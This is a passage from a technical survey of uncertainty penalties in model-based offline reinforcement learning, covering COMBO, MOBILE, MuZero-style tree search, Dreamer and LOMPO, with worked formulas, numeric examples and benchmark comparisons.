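where $d$ is the frequency of the pair in the data. This has the same effect as changing the reward by the last term. With $f = 0.5$ and imagined data that come from the current policy, a pair that occurs only in rollouts loses $2\beta$, a pair that is equally common in both loses nothing, and a pair that occurs only in the data gains $2\beta$. An agent that stays among purely imagined pairs loses $2\beta$ at every step, or $200\beta$ in all at a discount of 0.99.

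Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that COMBO's learned values are a lower bound on the true ones, without assuming that the model's error can be measured. Since the update raises some values, it is safer to read the bound as applying to a policy's average value than to every state-action pair. They reported that COMBO had the best score on 9 of 12 D4RL datasets. In a later table by Sims and colleagues, COMBO averages 66.8, below both MOPO and RAVL.

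COMBO can compensate for some reward-head errors without detecting them. Its model predicts rewards as well as next states, and the $2\beta$ it subtracts from a purely imagined pair can offset an overestimate of up to $2\beta$ in that pair's reward. This penalty is the same whether the reward is perfectly predictable or a guess. It doesn't protect against reward errors in pairs that are common in both rollouts and data, but the recorded rewards for those pairs at least move the value in the right direction.

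### MOBILE: disagreement between Bellman targets

MOBILE, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the ensemble of dynamics models but changes what the agent compares. Each model $i$ predicts a next state $s'_i$, the agent works out the Bellman target that follows from it, and the penalty is the spread of those targets:

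$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{sd}_i\Big[r + \gamma\, Q\big(s'_i, \pi(s'_i)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose four models predict next states to which the value head assigns values of 40, 50, 50 and 60. With a discount of 0.99, the standard deviation of the discounted values is about 7. If the models disagree just as much about the next state but all four states are worth 50, the standard deviation is zero, while a penalty on disagreement about the states themselves would be as large as before. The telescoping lemma in the previous section supports MOBILE's choice, because it expresses the error from a wrong transition as a difference in value, not a distance between states. Sun and colleagues report that their penalty is much closer to the true error in the Bellman target than earlier penalties are.

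MOBILE's comparison relies on the value head but doesn't test whether that head is accurate. If all the models predict the same edge-of-reach state, the value head assigns them all the same arbitrary value and the penalty falls to zero. This is why MOBILE's performance collapsed with the true simulator. RAVL compares several value heads at one next state, whereas MOBILE compares several next states using one value estimate. EfficientTDMPC varies both the value heads and the next states.

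MOBILE's penalty can reflect reward-head errors only if each model's target uses that model's own predicted reward. In *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024) write the reward as a fixed function of the state and action, so it is the same in every target and adds nothing to the spread. In the corridor from the first section, four reward heads predicted 1, 1, 3 and 3. If the models agreed on the next state, the fixed reward would give a spread of zero and therefore no penalty, while using each model's own predicted reward would give a spread of 1.

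The theory behind such penalties shows what this omission costs. Akgül and colleagues quote a theorem of Jin and others, which assumes that a penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$ is, with high probability, at least as large as the error in the Bellman target for every state and action. The trained policy then falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$2\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

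over an episode of $H$ steps. If the agent has to learn the reward, an error in the reward is also an error in the Bellman target, so $\Gamma$ has to cover it. A penalty that reflects only the next state doesn't, and the guarantee lapses.

Akgül and colleagues address a different weakness. MOBILE estimates its spread from about ten samples, and for normally distributed targets, a standard deviation estimated from ten samples is typically off by about 24 per cent. Their method, MOMBO, avoids sampling by passing the mean and variance of the predicted next state through the value network layer by layer. At each layer, it uses exact formulas to calculate the mean and variance of the output for a normally distributed input, then treats that output as normal too. MOMBO learned faster than the sampling methods and reached about the same final scores. It also treats the reward as fixed.

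Later methods mostly keep MOBILE's idea. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts the same kind of spread from the reward and adds a tree search. The 2026 energy-based method of Fang and colleagues, described in the previous section, penalises disagreement about the value of the next state.

A modest change to RAVL would let reward doubt reach the value estimate. Each value head could learn from a reward head of its own:

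$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow \hat r_n(s,a) + \gamma \min_i Q^i\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

Suppose the agent can stay in a state where the four reward heads predict 1, 1, 3 and 3. With a discount of 0.99, averaging the rewards gives a value of 200. Under the modified update, the lowest value head settles at 100, which is the return if the lowest reward prediction is correct at every step, and the highest settles at 102. The value heads then differ by at most 2, so a penalty based on their disagreement would reflect little of the uncertainty that the minimum already accounts for.

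## Tree search with learned rewards and values: MuZero

MuZero combines the outputs of its reward and value heads in a tree search, then chooses a move based on how often the search visited it. An uncertainty penalty can therefore be added at several points in this process, and its effect depends on where it is added.

### One search, step by step

The search first encodes the recent observations as a latent state $s^0$, the root of the tree. Each edge represents an action $a$ in a latent state $s$. The edge stores the predicted reward and next latent state, the prior probability $P$ that the policy network gives the action, a visit count $N$ and an average return $Q$. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' version, every simulation has three stages.

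In the selection stage, the search moves down from the root, each time taking the action with the highest

$$\bar Q(s,a) + c(n)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad c(n) = 1.25 + \ln\Big(1 + \frac{n+1}{19{,}652}\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the search has chosen an action in $s$, and $\bar Q$ is the average return, rescaled so that the lowest in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. The second term is a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits.

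The prior strongly influences a short search. After 49 simulations, an untried action with a prior of 1 per cent has a bonus of just under 0.09. If its $\bar Q$ starts at 0, the search will try it only when every other action scores less than that.

Expansion begins when the search reaches an untried edge. The model predicts the reward and the next latent state, and the value head estimates the return from that state.

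In the backup stage, the search adds up the path. If the path has predicted rewards $r^1,\dots,r^l$ and ends at a leaf with value $v^l$, the action at step $k$ receives the return

$$G = r^k + \gamma r^{k+1} + \dots + \gamma^{l-k} r^l + \gamma^{l-k+1} v^l$$

Suppose a path has rewards of 1 and 2 and a leaf value of 10, with a discount of 0.9. The estimated return for the first action is 1 + 1.8 + 8.1 = 10.9. If three earlier simulations of that action averaged 9.9, its new average is 10.15.

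After the last simulation, the agent picks an action at the root with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$. The temperature $T$ controls randomness, and a low $T$ makes the agent almost always pick the most visited action.

### Four places for a penalty

| Place | What changes |
|---|---|
| Edge reward | Every return that passes through the edge |
| Leaf value | The return of the one simulation that created the leaf |
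| Selection rule | Where the search goes, but not the returns it records |
| Final choice | Only the comparison between actions at the root |

In the example, subtracting 1 from the second reward lowers the first action's return by 0.9 in every simulation that uses that edge. Subtracting 1 from the leaf value lowers the return by 0.81 in only one simulation, because later simulations through that leaf continue to new leaves with their own values. A leaf penalty therefore has to apply to every new leaf. This penalty matters most in shallow trees, where most of the score comes from the value head.

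A penalty in the selection rule sends fewer simulations to uncertain branches. This changes both behaviour and training, because the agent acts on visit counts and the prior learns to match them. A penalty on the final choice is the easiest to add, but by then the search has used its simulations and picked continuations within each branch without regard to their uncertainty.

On Atari, MuZero trains the value head on a target that includes the search's value estimate, weighted by 0.997¹⁰ (about 0.97), so a penalty on the search tree's edges or leaves also enters that target. In board games, the target is the game's final result, which does not include the penalty.

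Because MuZero rescales $Q$, a large penalty on one branch can make it hard for the search to distinguish between sound actions elsewhere. Suppose two sound actions have average returns of 10 and 12, and the lowest return in the tree is 0. Their rescaled values are 0.83 and 1. If a severe penalty gives another branch a return of −200, the rescaled values become 0.991 and 1. The gap between them is then much smaller than the bonus of 0.09 for the barely plausible action above. A milder penalty, or a limit on how far one branch can widen the range used for rescaling, would avoid this.

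### What the search does with an inaccurate model

The case for a penalty depends on how inaccurate the predictions are where the search goes. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the model's discounted sum of predicted rewards for a sequence of actions with the sum that the real environment gave:

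$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

This measure leaves out the value head, so it tests the reward head on latent states that the model has predicted. For the policy that collected the training data, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). None of these horizons was longer than the sequences the agents trained on.

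He and colleagues then checked every sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error, and this pattern seemed to strengthen with training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also had large errors on the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search can't reliably find a better policy if the model is inaccurate for that policy.

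To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the prior with a uniform one, so that the search had no preference among untried actions. Planning with the learned model still worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, planning beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but not in Breakout.

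Unlike normal MuZero, the experiment by He and colleagues replaced the value head's estimates at the leaves with random rollouts in the model, up to a planning horizon of 128 steps in Lunar Lander. This isolates the model's contribution, but takes the model far beyond its training horizon. As a control, they ran the same search with the true environment. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true one, which points to model error. This was not the case in Breakout, so the failure there is weaker evidence about the model.

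He and colleagues conclude that the prior makes planning more conservative as well as faster. Early in training on Cart Pole, searches with the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions and had smaller prediction errors than searches with a uniform prior. This conservatism is a side effect of the prior, which MuZero's designers included to guide the search towards promising moves.

The prior is also an unreliable form of caution because it measures how often the search has favoured an action, not how reliable the agent's estimate of its reward is. If the reward head overrates a familiar action, a high prior sends more simulations to it. The prior is also trained on the search results, so an agent that repeatedly favours an overrated branch will eventually give it a high prior, and an offline agent cannot discover the mistake.

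### When more search makes play worse

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's Atari scores rose until about 100 simulations per move and then declined slightly. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. They attribute the difference to a less accurate model on Atari.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause by adding a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures. They trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the board games, the decoded positions matched the real game well even over long sequences. In the Atari games, the decoded images stayed close to the real game for about five steps, the length of the training sequences, and then drifted.

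In some games, such as Gomoku and Pong, the error in the predicted values stayed bounded. In Gomoku it levelled off at around 0.2. In Go, averaging the values along a path gave a much smaller error than using a single value, probably because some estimates were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging over 15 or 30 steps made no significant difference, which suggests that the estimates were consistently wrong in one direction.

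Guei and colleagues measured performance relative to a baseline of 400 simulations. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already had an optimal score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse after thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest that value errors accumulate and eventually mislead the search, though the experiment doesn't separate errors in the value head from errors in the reward head.

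They also argue theoretically that tree search still finds the best action if the average error of each action's value shrinks to zero as simulations accumulate. A constant overestimate in one branch violates this condition, though random errors can meet it. The search also returns to branches with high estimates, so it samples errors unevenly.

Searches can continue past the end of the game, because MuZero checks for illegal moves only at the root and treats final states like any others. Guei and colleagues found that values in Gomoku stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. But the Gomoku model has no reward head. In a model with one, any reward predicted after the end would count towards the return.

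### Errors that the training loss allows

More data would reduce many of these errors, but not all. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives two counterexamples for a simplified MuZero loss that compares only predicted and observed rewards along recorded actions.

In the first, the opening move leads to state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, and in C these rewards are reversed. An agent that observes which state it is in can always earn 1. Jiang compares the true model with a wrong one in which the opening move always leads to a third state, B, where both actions earn 0.5.

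The loss replays the recorded actions but samples the next state from the model. The true model samples the wrong state half the time and is then off by 1, so its expected squared error is 1/2. The wrong model is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is 1/4. Even with infinite data, minimizing this loss selects the wrong model, which assigns the best policy a value of 0.5 instead of 1.

MuZero's value head has a similar problem. *λ-models* (2023) and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) prove that the correct value function need not minimise MuZero's value loss in a stochastic environment, even if the transition model is exact. If two equally likely next states are worth 0 and 10, and the model draws its next state independently of the data, a correct value head has an expected squared error of 50, while one that predicts 5 for both states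 has an error of 25.

An ensemble offers little help here, because every member learns from the same faulty loss. If they all predict 5, their disagreement is zero.

Jiang's second counterexample has no randomness. The agent chooses left or right $H$ times, and earns 1 if the last choice is left and 0 if it is right. A wrong model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for choosing right every time. Random play produces that sequence with probability $2^{-H}$, or about one in a million for $H = 20$, so 10,000 recorded games have about a 1 per cent chance of containing it.

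But a planner that maximises predicted return will choose that sequence if it finds it. A penalty is more likely to work here, because separately trained reward heads may well disagree about a sequence that none of them has seen. Jiang notes that a model trained to predict the next state accurately would avoid the error with far less data, because it would learn that earlier choices have no lasting effect.

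### Adding up uncertainty along a path

The methods in earlier sections mostly attach a penalty to one step at a time. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, instead estimate the uncertainty of a whole simulated return. Each new node stores the variance (the squared standard deviation) of its predicted reward and of its value estimate. For a path of $T$ steps, the backup computes

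$$\mathrm{Var}[G] = \sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat r_j] + \gamma^{2T}\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat V_T]$$

The discount appears as $\gamma^{2j}$ because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma^j$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^{2j}$. The formula assumes that the reward errors at different steps are independent of one another and of the error in the leaf value.

Many simulations pass through the same action, and they all use the same networks, so their errors are unlikely to be independent either. Oren and colleagues therefore average the standard deviations of the simulations to get $\sigma(s,a)$, which can't be smaller than the standard deviation of the average return. The search then replaces $Q$ in its selection rule with

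$$Q(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

They use a positive $\beta$, which makes the agent explore by seeking out uncertain branches. One test was Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent must make a long series of correct moves to reach a single reward. On a 40 × 40 grid, their version of MuZero reached the reward in all 23 runs, after an average of 14,339 steps. Plain MuZero never reached it in 20 runs. A version that added uncertainty only at the final choice succeeded in 57 per cent of its 21 runs, and the successful runs took 29,945 steps on average. For exploration, at least, using uncertainty during the search helps.

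The MuZero agent had unusually good uncertainty estimates in these runs because Oren and colleagues gave it the true environment model, to track which state each simulation had reached, and a count of past visits to that state. A practical agent would have to estimate its uncertainty from latent states.

### Reversing the sign

Oren and colleagues suggest a negative $\beta$ for cautious agents, particularly offline ones, but didn't test it. Suppose the search compares two branches, each with two rewards and a leaf value of 5, at a discount of 0.9. In the familiar branch, both rewards are 1, and the standard deviations are 0.1 for each reward and 0.5 for the leaf. In the unfamiliar branch, both rewards are 1.5, and all three standard deviations are 1.

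| Branch | Predicted return | Standard deviation | Score, $\beta = 1$ | Score, $\beta = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.95 | 0.43 | 6.38 | 5.52 |
| Unfamiliar | 6.90 | 1.57 | 8.47 | 5.33 |

For the unfamiliar branch, the variance is 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 = 2.47, and its square root is 1.57. An agent with $\beta = 1$ or $\beta = 0$ prefers this branch, while an agent with $\beta = -1$ prefers the familiar one.

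The formulas for combining uncertainty work equally well with either sign. The guarantee does not. Oren and colleagues prove that, for known transitions and unbiased reward estimates, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$Q^*(s,a) \le \max_\pi\left(\hat Q^\pi(s,a) + \frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\,\mathrm{sd}\big[\hat Q^\pi(s,a)\big]\right)$$

where $Q^*$ is the true value under the best policy. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity strays far from its average, to that one policy. Taking the maximum over all policies can only raise the bound.

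A cautious agent needs a lower bound on the value of the policy it chooses, and it chooses that policy partly because its estimated value is high. For one policy fixed in advance and $\delta = 0.1$, Chebyshev's inequality requires subtracting 3.2 standard deviations from the estimate. To cover any choice among 100 policies, the same method requires subtracting 31.6 standard deviations. Stronger assumptions about the errors would reduce that number, but changing the sign of $\beta$ does not remove the selection effect.

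The theorem also fails when the transitions are learned, as Oren and colleagues acknowledge, because the return is no longer a linear function of what the agent is uncertain about. It therefore doesn't apply to MuZero, which learns its transitions.

### When reward errors are correlated

The assumption of independent errors matters more for caution than for exploration, because underestimating uncertainty may slow an explorer's learning but leaves a cautious agent unprotected against those errors.

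One network predicts all the rewards on a path, and similar latent states are likely to get similar errors. The full variance of the reward sum is

$$\sum_j \gamma^{2j}\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat r_j] + 2\sum_{i<j}\gamma^{i+j}\,\mathrm{Cov}[\hat r_i,\hat r_j]$$

where the covariance is positive if two errors tend to have the same sign. The independent formula leaves out the second sum.

Suppose a path has 16 rewards, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the discount is 0.99. The standard deviation of their discounted sum is 1.9 if the errors are independent, 5.4 if every pair of steps has a correlation of 0.5, and 7.4 if the agent stays in one state and makes the same error every time. Now suppose the path's predicted return is 4 higher than that of an alternative with negligible uncertainty. A penalty of one standard deviation leaves the path 2.1 ahead under the independent formula. If the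 errors are identical, the correct penalty is 7.4, which puts the path 3.4 behind.

Reward errors at different steps can also cancel. Guei and colleagues found that reward error in Pong spiked regularly because the model's predicted rewards didn't line up in time with the real ones. If a model predicts a reward of 1 a step late, it makes two errors of size 1 but changes the return by only 0.003 at MuZero's discount. The formula that assumes independent errors greatly overstates the uncertainty in this case.

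Oren and colleagues mention the safe alternative of adding the discounted standard deviations instead of the variances. The total is never too small, however the errors are related. A penalty on each edge reward does this automatically, because the backup adds the penalties along the path. This makes the agent too cautious when errors cancel.

An agent with several reward heads could avoid both problems by adding up each head's predicted rewards along the path and comparing the totals. If four heads predict 1, 1, 3 and 3 at each of 16 steps, their totals are 14.9, 14.9, 44.6 and 44.6, with a standard deviation of 14.9. The independent formula gives only 3.7. A late reward would also count as only a small error. Like any ensemble method, though, this one misses errors that all the heads share.

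### Offline versions of MuZero

Most offline versions of MuZero restrict the policy or the search without changing the predicted rewards. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of offline learning in the video game StarCraft II, reports that training the policy and value estimate together can diverge. One of its MuZero agents therefore only learns to imitate the recorded players and uses search only when it plays.

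MuZero Unplugged, an offline version from 2021, runs a full tree search on recorded states to produce new training targets. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, argue that this search wanders into latent states far from the data, where errors in the predicted rewards, values and next states compound. Their method, ROSMO, looks only one step ahead. It estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour,

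$$\mathrm{adv}(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$$

and multiplies the action's prior probability by $\exp(\mathrm{adv})$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A second training term makes the policy imitate recorded actions that have a positive advantage.

ROSMO had a normalised score of 194 per cent on a set of Atari games, compared with 151 per cent for MuZero Unplugged. It reached 150 per cent in about one hour, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours. Shorter search and imitation both limit exploitation, but neither estimates how uncertain a reward is. Liu and colleagues mention penalising the predicted rewards of unfamiliar actions as possible future work.

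*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* does include a penalty of this kind. Its agent, BA-MCTS, learns an ensemble of transition and reward models and subtracts a penalty from the reward on each edge. As in MOBILE, the penalty is the spread of the models' Bellman targets. Each target uses that model's own predicted reward, so the penalty also reflects disagreement about the reward. BA-MCTS learns the world model first and trains the policy afterwards, so it isn't strictly a MuZero variant. It also searches only during training and acts with the resulting policy.

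The agent starts by weighting all its models equally. After each transition, it gives more weight to the models under which that transition and reward were more likely. This greatly reduced reward errors on some tasks, such as from 385 to 71 in imagined rollouts on the Hopper medium-expert dataset. On the HalfCheetah datasets, the errors were below 0.12 with either weighting. The researchers measured these errors by replaying the same actions in the real simulator, so the errors include the effect of imagined and real states drifting apart.

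BA-MCTS averaged 80.3 on the 12 standard D4RL datasets, compared with 76.5 for MOBILE. That lead is uncertain because the BA-MCTS researchers ran MOBILE themselves, and Sims and colleagues report an average of 80.0 for it. In a more controlled comparison, adding tree search to an otherwise unchanged agent raised the average from 71.1 to 74.5. Removing the penalty lowered average performance, which supports using one within the search. That test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from penalizing uncertainty about the reward, because the penalty also includes uncertainty about the next state.

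The same researchers also ran Sampled EfficientZero, a MuZero variant without an uncertainty penalty, on the D4RL datasets. It did much worse than BA-MCTS and took longer to train. They suggest that relying on a single model makes Sampled EfficientZero vulnerable to errors. But it also learns its model and policy at the same time, so the missing penalty may not be the main reason it did worse.

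## Policies trained in imagination: Dreamer

MuZero searches each time it chooses a move, whereas Dreamer uses a very large number of imagined rollouts to train an actor that later picks actions without comparing possible futures. An uncertainty penalty therefore has to lower the imagined rewards or values while the actor is learning.

### One update, step by step

As described in the first section, DreamerV3 starts its imagined rollouts from encoded states of recorded experience. At each step the actor samples an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and the reward head predicts a reward. A rollout has 16 latent states. The first 15 contribute rewards, and the critic's value for the last one stands in for everything after it. If the episode doesn't end, the $\lambda$-return from the first section expands to

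$$R^\lambda_1 = \sum_{k=0}^{14}(\gamma\lambda)^k\, r_{1+k} \;+\; \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{14}(\gamma\lambda)^k\, v_{1+k} \;+\; (\gamma\lambda)^{15}\, v_{16}$$

With DreamerV3's settings of $\gamma = 0.997$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the weights on the rewards sum to 10.5 and the weights on the critic's values sum to 0.97.

Errors in the predicted reward affect the imagined return both directly and through the critic. Suppose the reward head predicts 0.1 too much throughout a region where the agent can stay. The imagined return immediately rises by 1.05. The critic then learns from the inflated returns, and its higher values raise the next returns, until its estimate is 0.1/0.003 = 33 too high.

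Hafner and colleagues added a second critic loss for environments where rewards are hard to predict. It only partly protects the critic from errors in the reward head, because its targets combine the recorded rewards with return estimates from the imagined rollouts.

### How the actor finds overrated states

Suppose the actor has two actions in some state. Action A has a true return of 1. Action B has a true return of 0, but it leads to a latent state where the reward head predicts too much reward, so B's imagined return is 1.5. At first the actor picks B 1 per cent of the time. The critic predicts the average imagined return, 1.005, which gives B an advantage of 0.495 and A an advantage of −0.005.

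For a simple actor with one adjustable score per action, the average push towards B is $0.5\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of B. The push grows 25-fold as $p$ rises, from 0.005 at 1 per cent to 0.125 at 50 per cent. Once the actor always picks B, the critic predicts 1.5 and the advantage is zero, so training appears to have converged, and if it is offline, nothing corrects the error.

DreamerV3's scaling of returns does little to limit this. The divisor $S$ is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the imagined returns, smoothed over time, so rare extreme returns hardly affect it. If most returns lie within a range of 10 and 1 per cent of them are near 1,000, $S$ stays near 10, and an action that leads to one of those returns can have a scaled advantage of almost 100. MuZero's rescaling would cap it at 1. Using percentiles does benefit pessimism, however, because a severe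 penalty on a few states doesn't make sound actions elsewhere harder to tell apart, as it can in MuZero.

The versions of Dreamer differ in whether the actor receives gradients through the reward head. The first Dreamer passed the gradient of the imagined return back through the critic, the reward head and the world model to the actor. DreamerV2 did the same for continuous control, such as making a robot walk, but learned Atari games from sampled returns. DreamerV3 uses sampled returns for both kinds of task, and Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the advantage. Following gradients leads the actor to errors much faster than sampling does, because without gradients the actor must first reach an overrated state by chance, as in the example above.

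Hafner and colleagues noticed that randomly initialized networks sometimes predicted large rewards, which delayed learning, so they set the output weights of the reward head and critic to zero at the start of training.

An agent that can check its mistakes may benefit from inflated imagined rewards. Tran and Yu add a bonus to the first imagined reward when predicted returns vary widely across action sequences, and phase it out after the agent's first success. A penalty would be subtracted from that same reward.

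### Why latent states make pessimism harder

In MOPO and MOReL, the networks' predictions differ in physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds, but the coordinates of a latent state have no such meaning. Doubling every latent coordinate and halving the weights that each network applies to them would leave all the world model's predictions unchanged, but would quadruple the squared disagreement between predicted latent states. A penalty weight that suits one training run may therefore be wrong for another.

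Several reward heads would at least disagree in units of reward, but they would all read the same latent state, so their disagreement couldn't reveal anything the encoder had left out. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for delivering a sealed box and 0 for an open one, and the encoder gives both deliveries the same latent state. If 90% of the boxes in the recordings are sealed, every reward head learns to predict 0.9 for either kind, so they don't disagree. If the open boxes are closer, the actor learns to fetch those and earns nothing. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the heads already predict the right average for that latent state.

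An encoder can easily lose a feature like this. Dreamer trains it to reproduce the image and to predict the recorded reward. A warning lamp that covers 2 × 2 pixels makes up 0.1 per cent of a 64 × 64 image, so omitting it adds little to the image error. Omitting it adds substantially to the reward error, but only if the lamp affected rewards in the data. If the lamp was off in every recording, neither objective trains the encoder to represent it.

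Encoders can also represent an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, trained a world model on a simulated walking robot in two visual styles, then gave it an episode in a third. When they decoded the latent states into images, the robot's colour and the background switched from one training style to the other partway through, and the robot's pose became hard to recover. Reward heads given such states could make nearly identical predictions for a situation the robot isn't in.

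### LOMPO: disagreement about latent dynamics

Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, brought MOPO's penalty to image-based agents. Their method, LOMPO, trains one encoder and $K$ models of the latent dynamics. At each imagined step, it picks one model at random to generate the next latent state and then computes how probable that state is under every model. The penalty is the variance of the logarithms of those probabilities:

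$$\tilde r_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_\theta\big(s^{(i)}_t, a_t\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\log \hat T_i(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big]$$

Here $s^{(i)}_t$ is the state that model $i$ predicts. If four models give log-probabilities of −2, −2, −6 and −6, the penalty is $4\lambda$. If all four give −6, the penalty is zero, although the state is unlikely under every model.

This measure partly avoids the problem with units, because doubling every latent coordinate shifts all the log-probabilities by the same amount and leaves their variance unchanged. The measure still isn't in units of reward, so $\lambda$ has to convert it. A single reward head $r_\theta$ scores all the predicted states, and LOMPO averages those scores without penalising their spread.

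Rafailov and colleagues tested LOMPO on 11 datasets from four simulated tasks, with scores scaled so that 100 matches an expert's performance. LOMPO averaged 80, compared with 37 for a similar agent without the penalty. The difference was greatest when a robot hand had to turn a pen, where LOMPO scored between 83 and 96 and the unpenalised agent no more than 5. When trained on expert recordings of a robot opening a door, both agents scored 0, while plain imitation scored 97.

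LOMPO was also tested on a real robot arm that had to close a desk drawer. The reward came from a classifier, trained on just 200 labelled images, that judged from the camera image whether the drawer was closed. In 24 of 25 attempts, LOMPO's policy moved the arm to the handle, hooked it and pushed the drawer in, but it closed the drawer fully in only 19. The three comparison agents never closed it.

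The researchers suspect that the classifier counted a slightly open drawer as closed. That would explain why the arm stopped early, since the policy would already have been receiving the full reward. They could have tested this explanation by checking the classifier's output at the end of the five incomplete pushes, but they didn't. If it is right, the experiment separates the two kinds of error, because the penalty on latent dynamics was enough to get the arm to the drawer but didn't correct a reward predictor that was wrong in familiar states.

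### Offline DreamerV2 on V-D4RL

Lu and colleagues built V-D4RL, an image-based counterpart to D4RL, with 15 datasets from three simulated bodies. For their baseline, they trained DreamerV2 on the fixed data with $K = 7$ dynamics models and the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu^k(s,a) - \mu^*(s,a)\big)^2$$

where $\mu^k$ is the prediction of model $k$ and $\mu^*$ is the average prediction. They used $\lambda = 10$ for most datasets, but 3 or 8 for some.

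In DreamerV2 the predictions $\mu^k$ are logits, the scores that a network turns into probabilities for each possible latent code. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a model with logits of 1, 2 and 3 predicts the same probabilities as one with 11, 12 and 13, but the formula counts this as strong disagreement. The ensemble predicts only the random part of the latent state, so the penalty also leaves out uncertainty about the memory.

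Sims and colleagues later added RAVL to this agent. RAVL trains several value heads towards the lowest of their estimates. The table gives scores on the eight datasets they used, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. DrQ+BC, an agent from Lu and colleagues, has no world model and combines ordinary value learning with imitation of the recorded actions.

| Dataset | Average in the data | DrQ+BC | LOMPO | Offline DreamerV2 | With RAVL |
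|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, random | 4.2 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 28.7 | 29.7 |
| Walker, mixed | 14.5 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 56.5 | 49.3 |
| Walker, medium | 44.0 | 46.8 | 43.4 | 34.1 | 48.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 70.4 | 86.4 | 39.2 | 43.9 | 47.6 |
| Cheetah, random | 0.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 | 31.7 | 36.9 |
| Cheetah, mixed | 19.1 | 44.8 | 36.3 | 61.6 | 57.6 |
| Cheetah, medium | 52.4 | 53.0 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
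| Cheetah, medium-expert | 70.7 | 50.6 | 11.9 | 10.4 | 12.6 |
| Average | 34.5 | 40.2 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 37.6 |

Offline DreamerV2 did best where the data were poor but varied. Trained on recordings of random behaviour, it learned policies far better than anything in them. On good but narrow data, it often did much worse than the recorded behaviour. On expert data (not in the table), it scored 4.8 for the walker, against 91.5 for plain imitation, and 10.9 for the cheetah, against 67.4.

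The penalty itself seems to be part of the problem. Lu and colleagues measured the penalty that world models trained on different walker datasets gave to 1,024 states from random behaviour. These states are least like the expert data, so the model trained on expert data should have been the most uncertain about them. But its average penalty was 0.262, lower than the 0.341 for the model trained on medium data. It also varied by only about 8 per cent from state to state. A penalty that is nearly the same everywhere can't guide the agent's choices, because every episode in these tasks has the same length.

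The agent did best with rollouts of five imagined steps. Its scores were 16 per cent lower on average with DreamerV2's usual 15 steps, and 6 per cent lower with two. Lu and colleagues think that the longer rollouts gave the policy more opportunity to exploit the model, even with the penalty.

RAVL raised the average by two points, which is small compared with the variation between runs, and most of the gain came from one dataset (walker, medium). Sims and colleagues call the result the new state of the art for this benchmark, but DrQ+BC has a higher average on the same eight datasets. They also kept the penalty on the dynamics, with $\lambda = 10$, because removing it made the results worse, although RAVL had worked without one on D4RL. With images, pessimism about values and pessimism about the model seem to address different problems.

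### Rewards that the reward head misses

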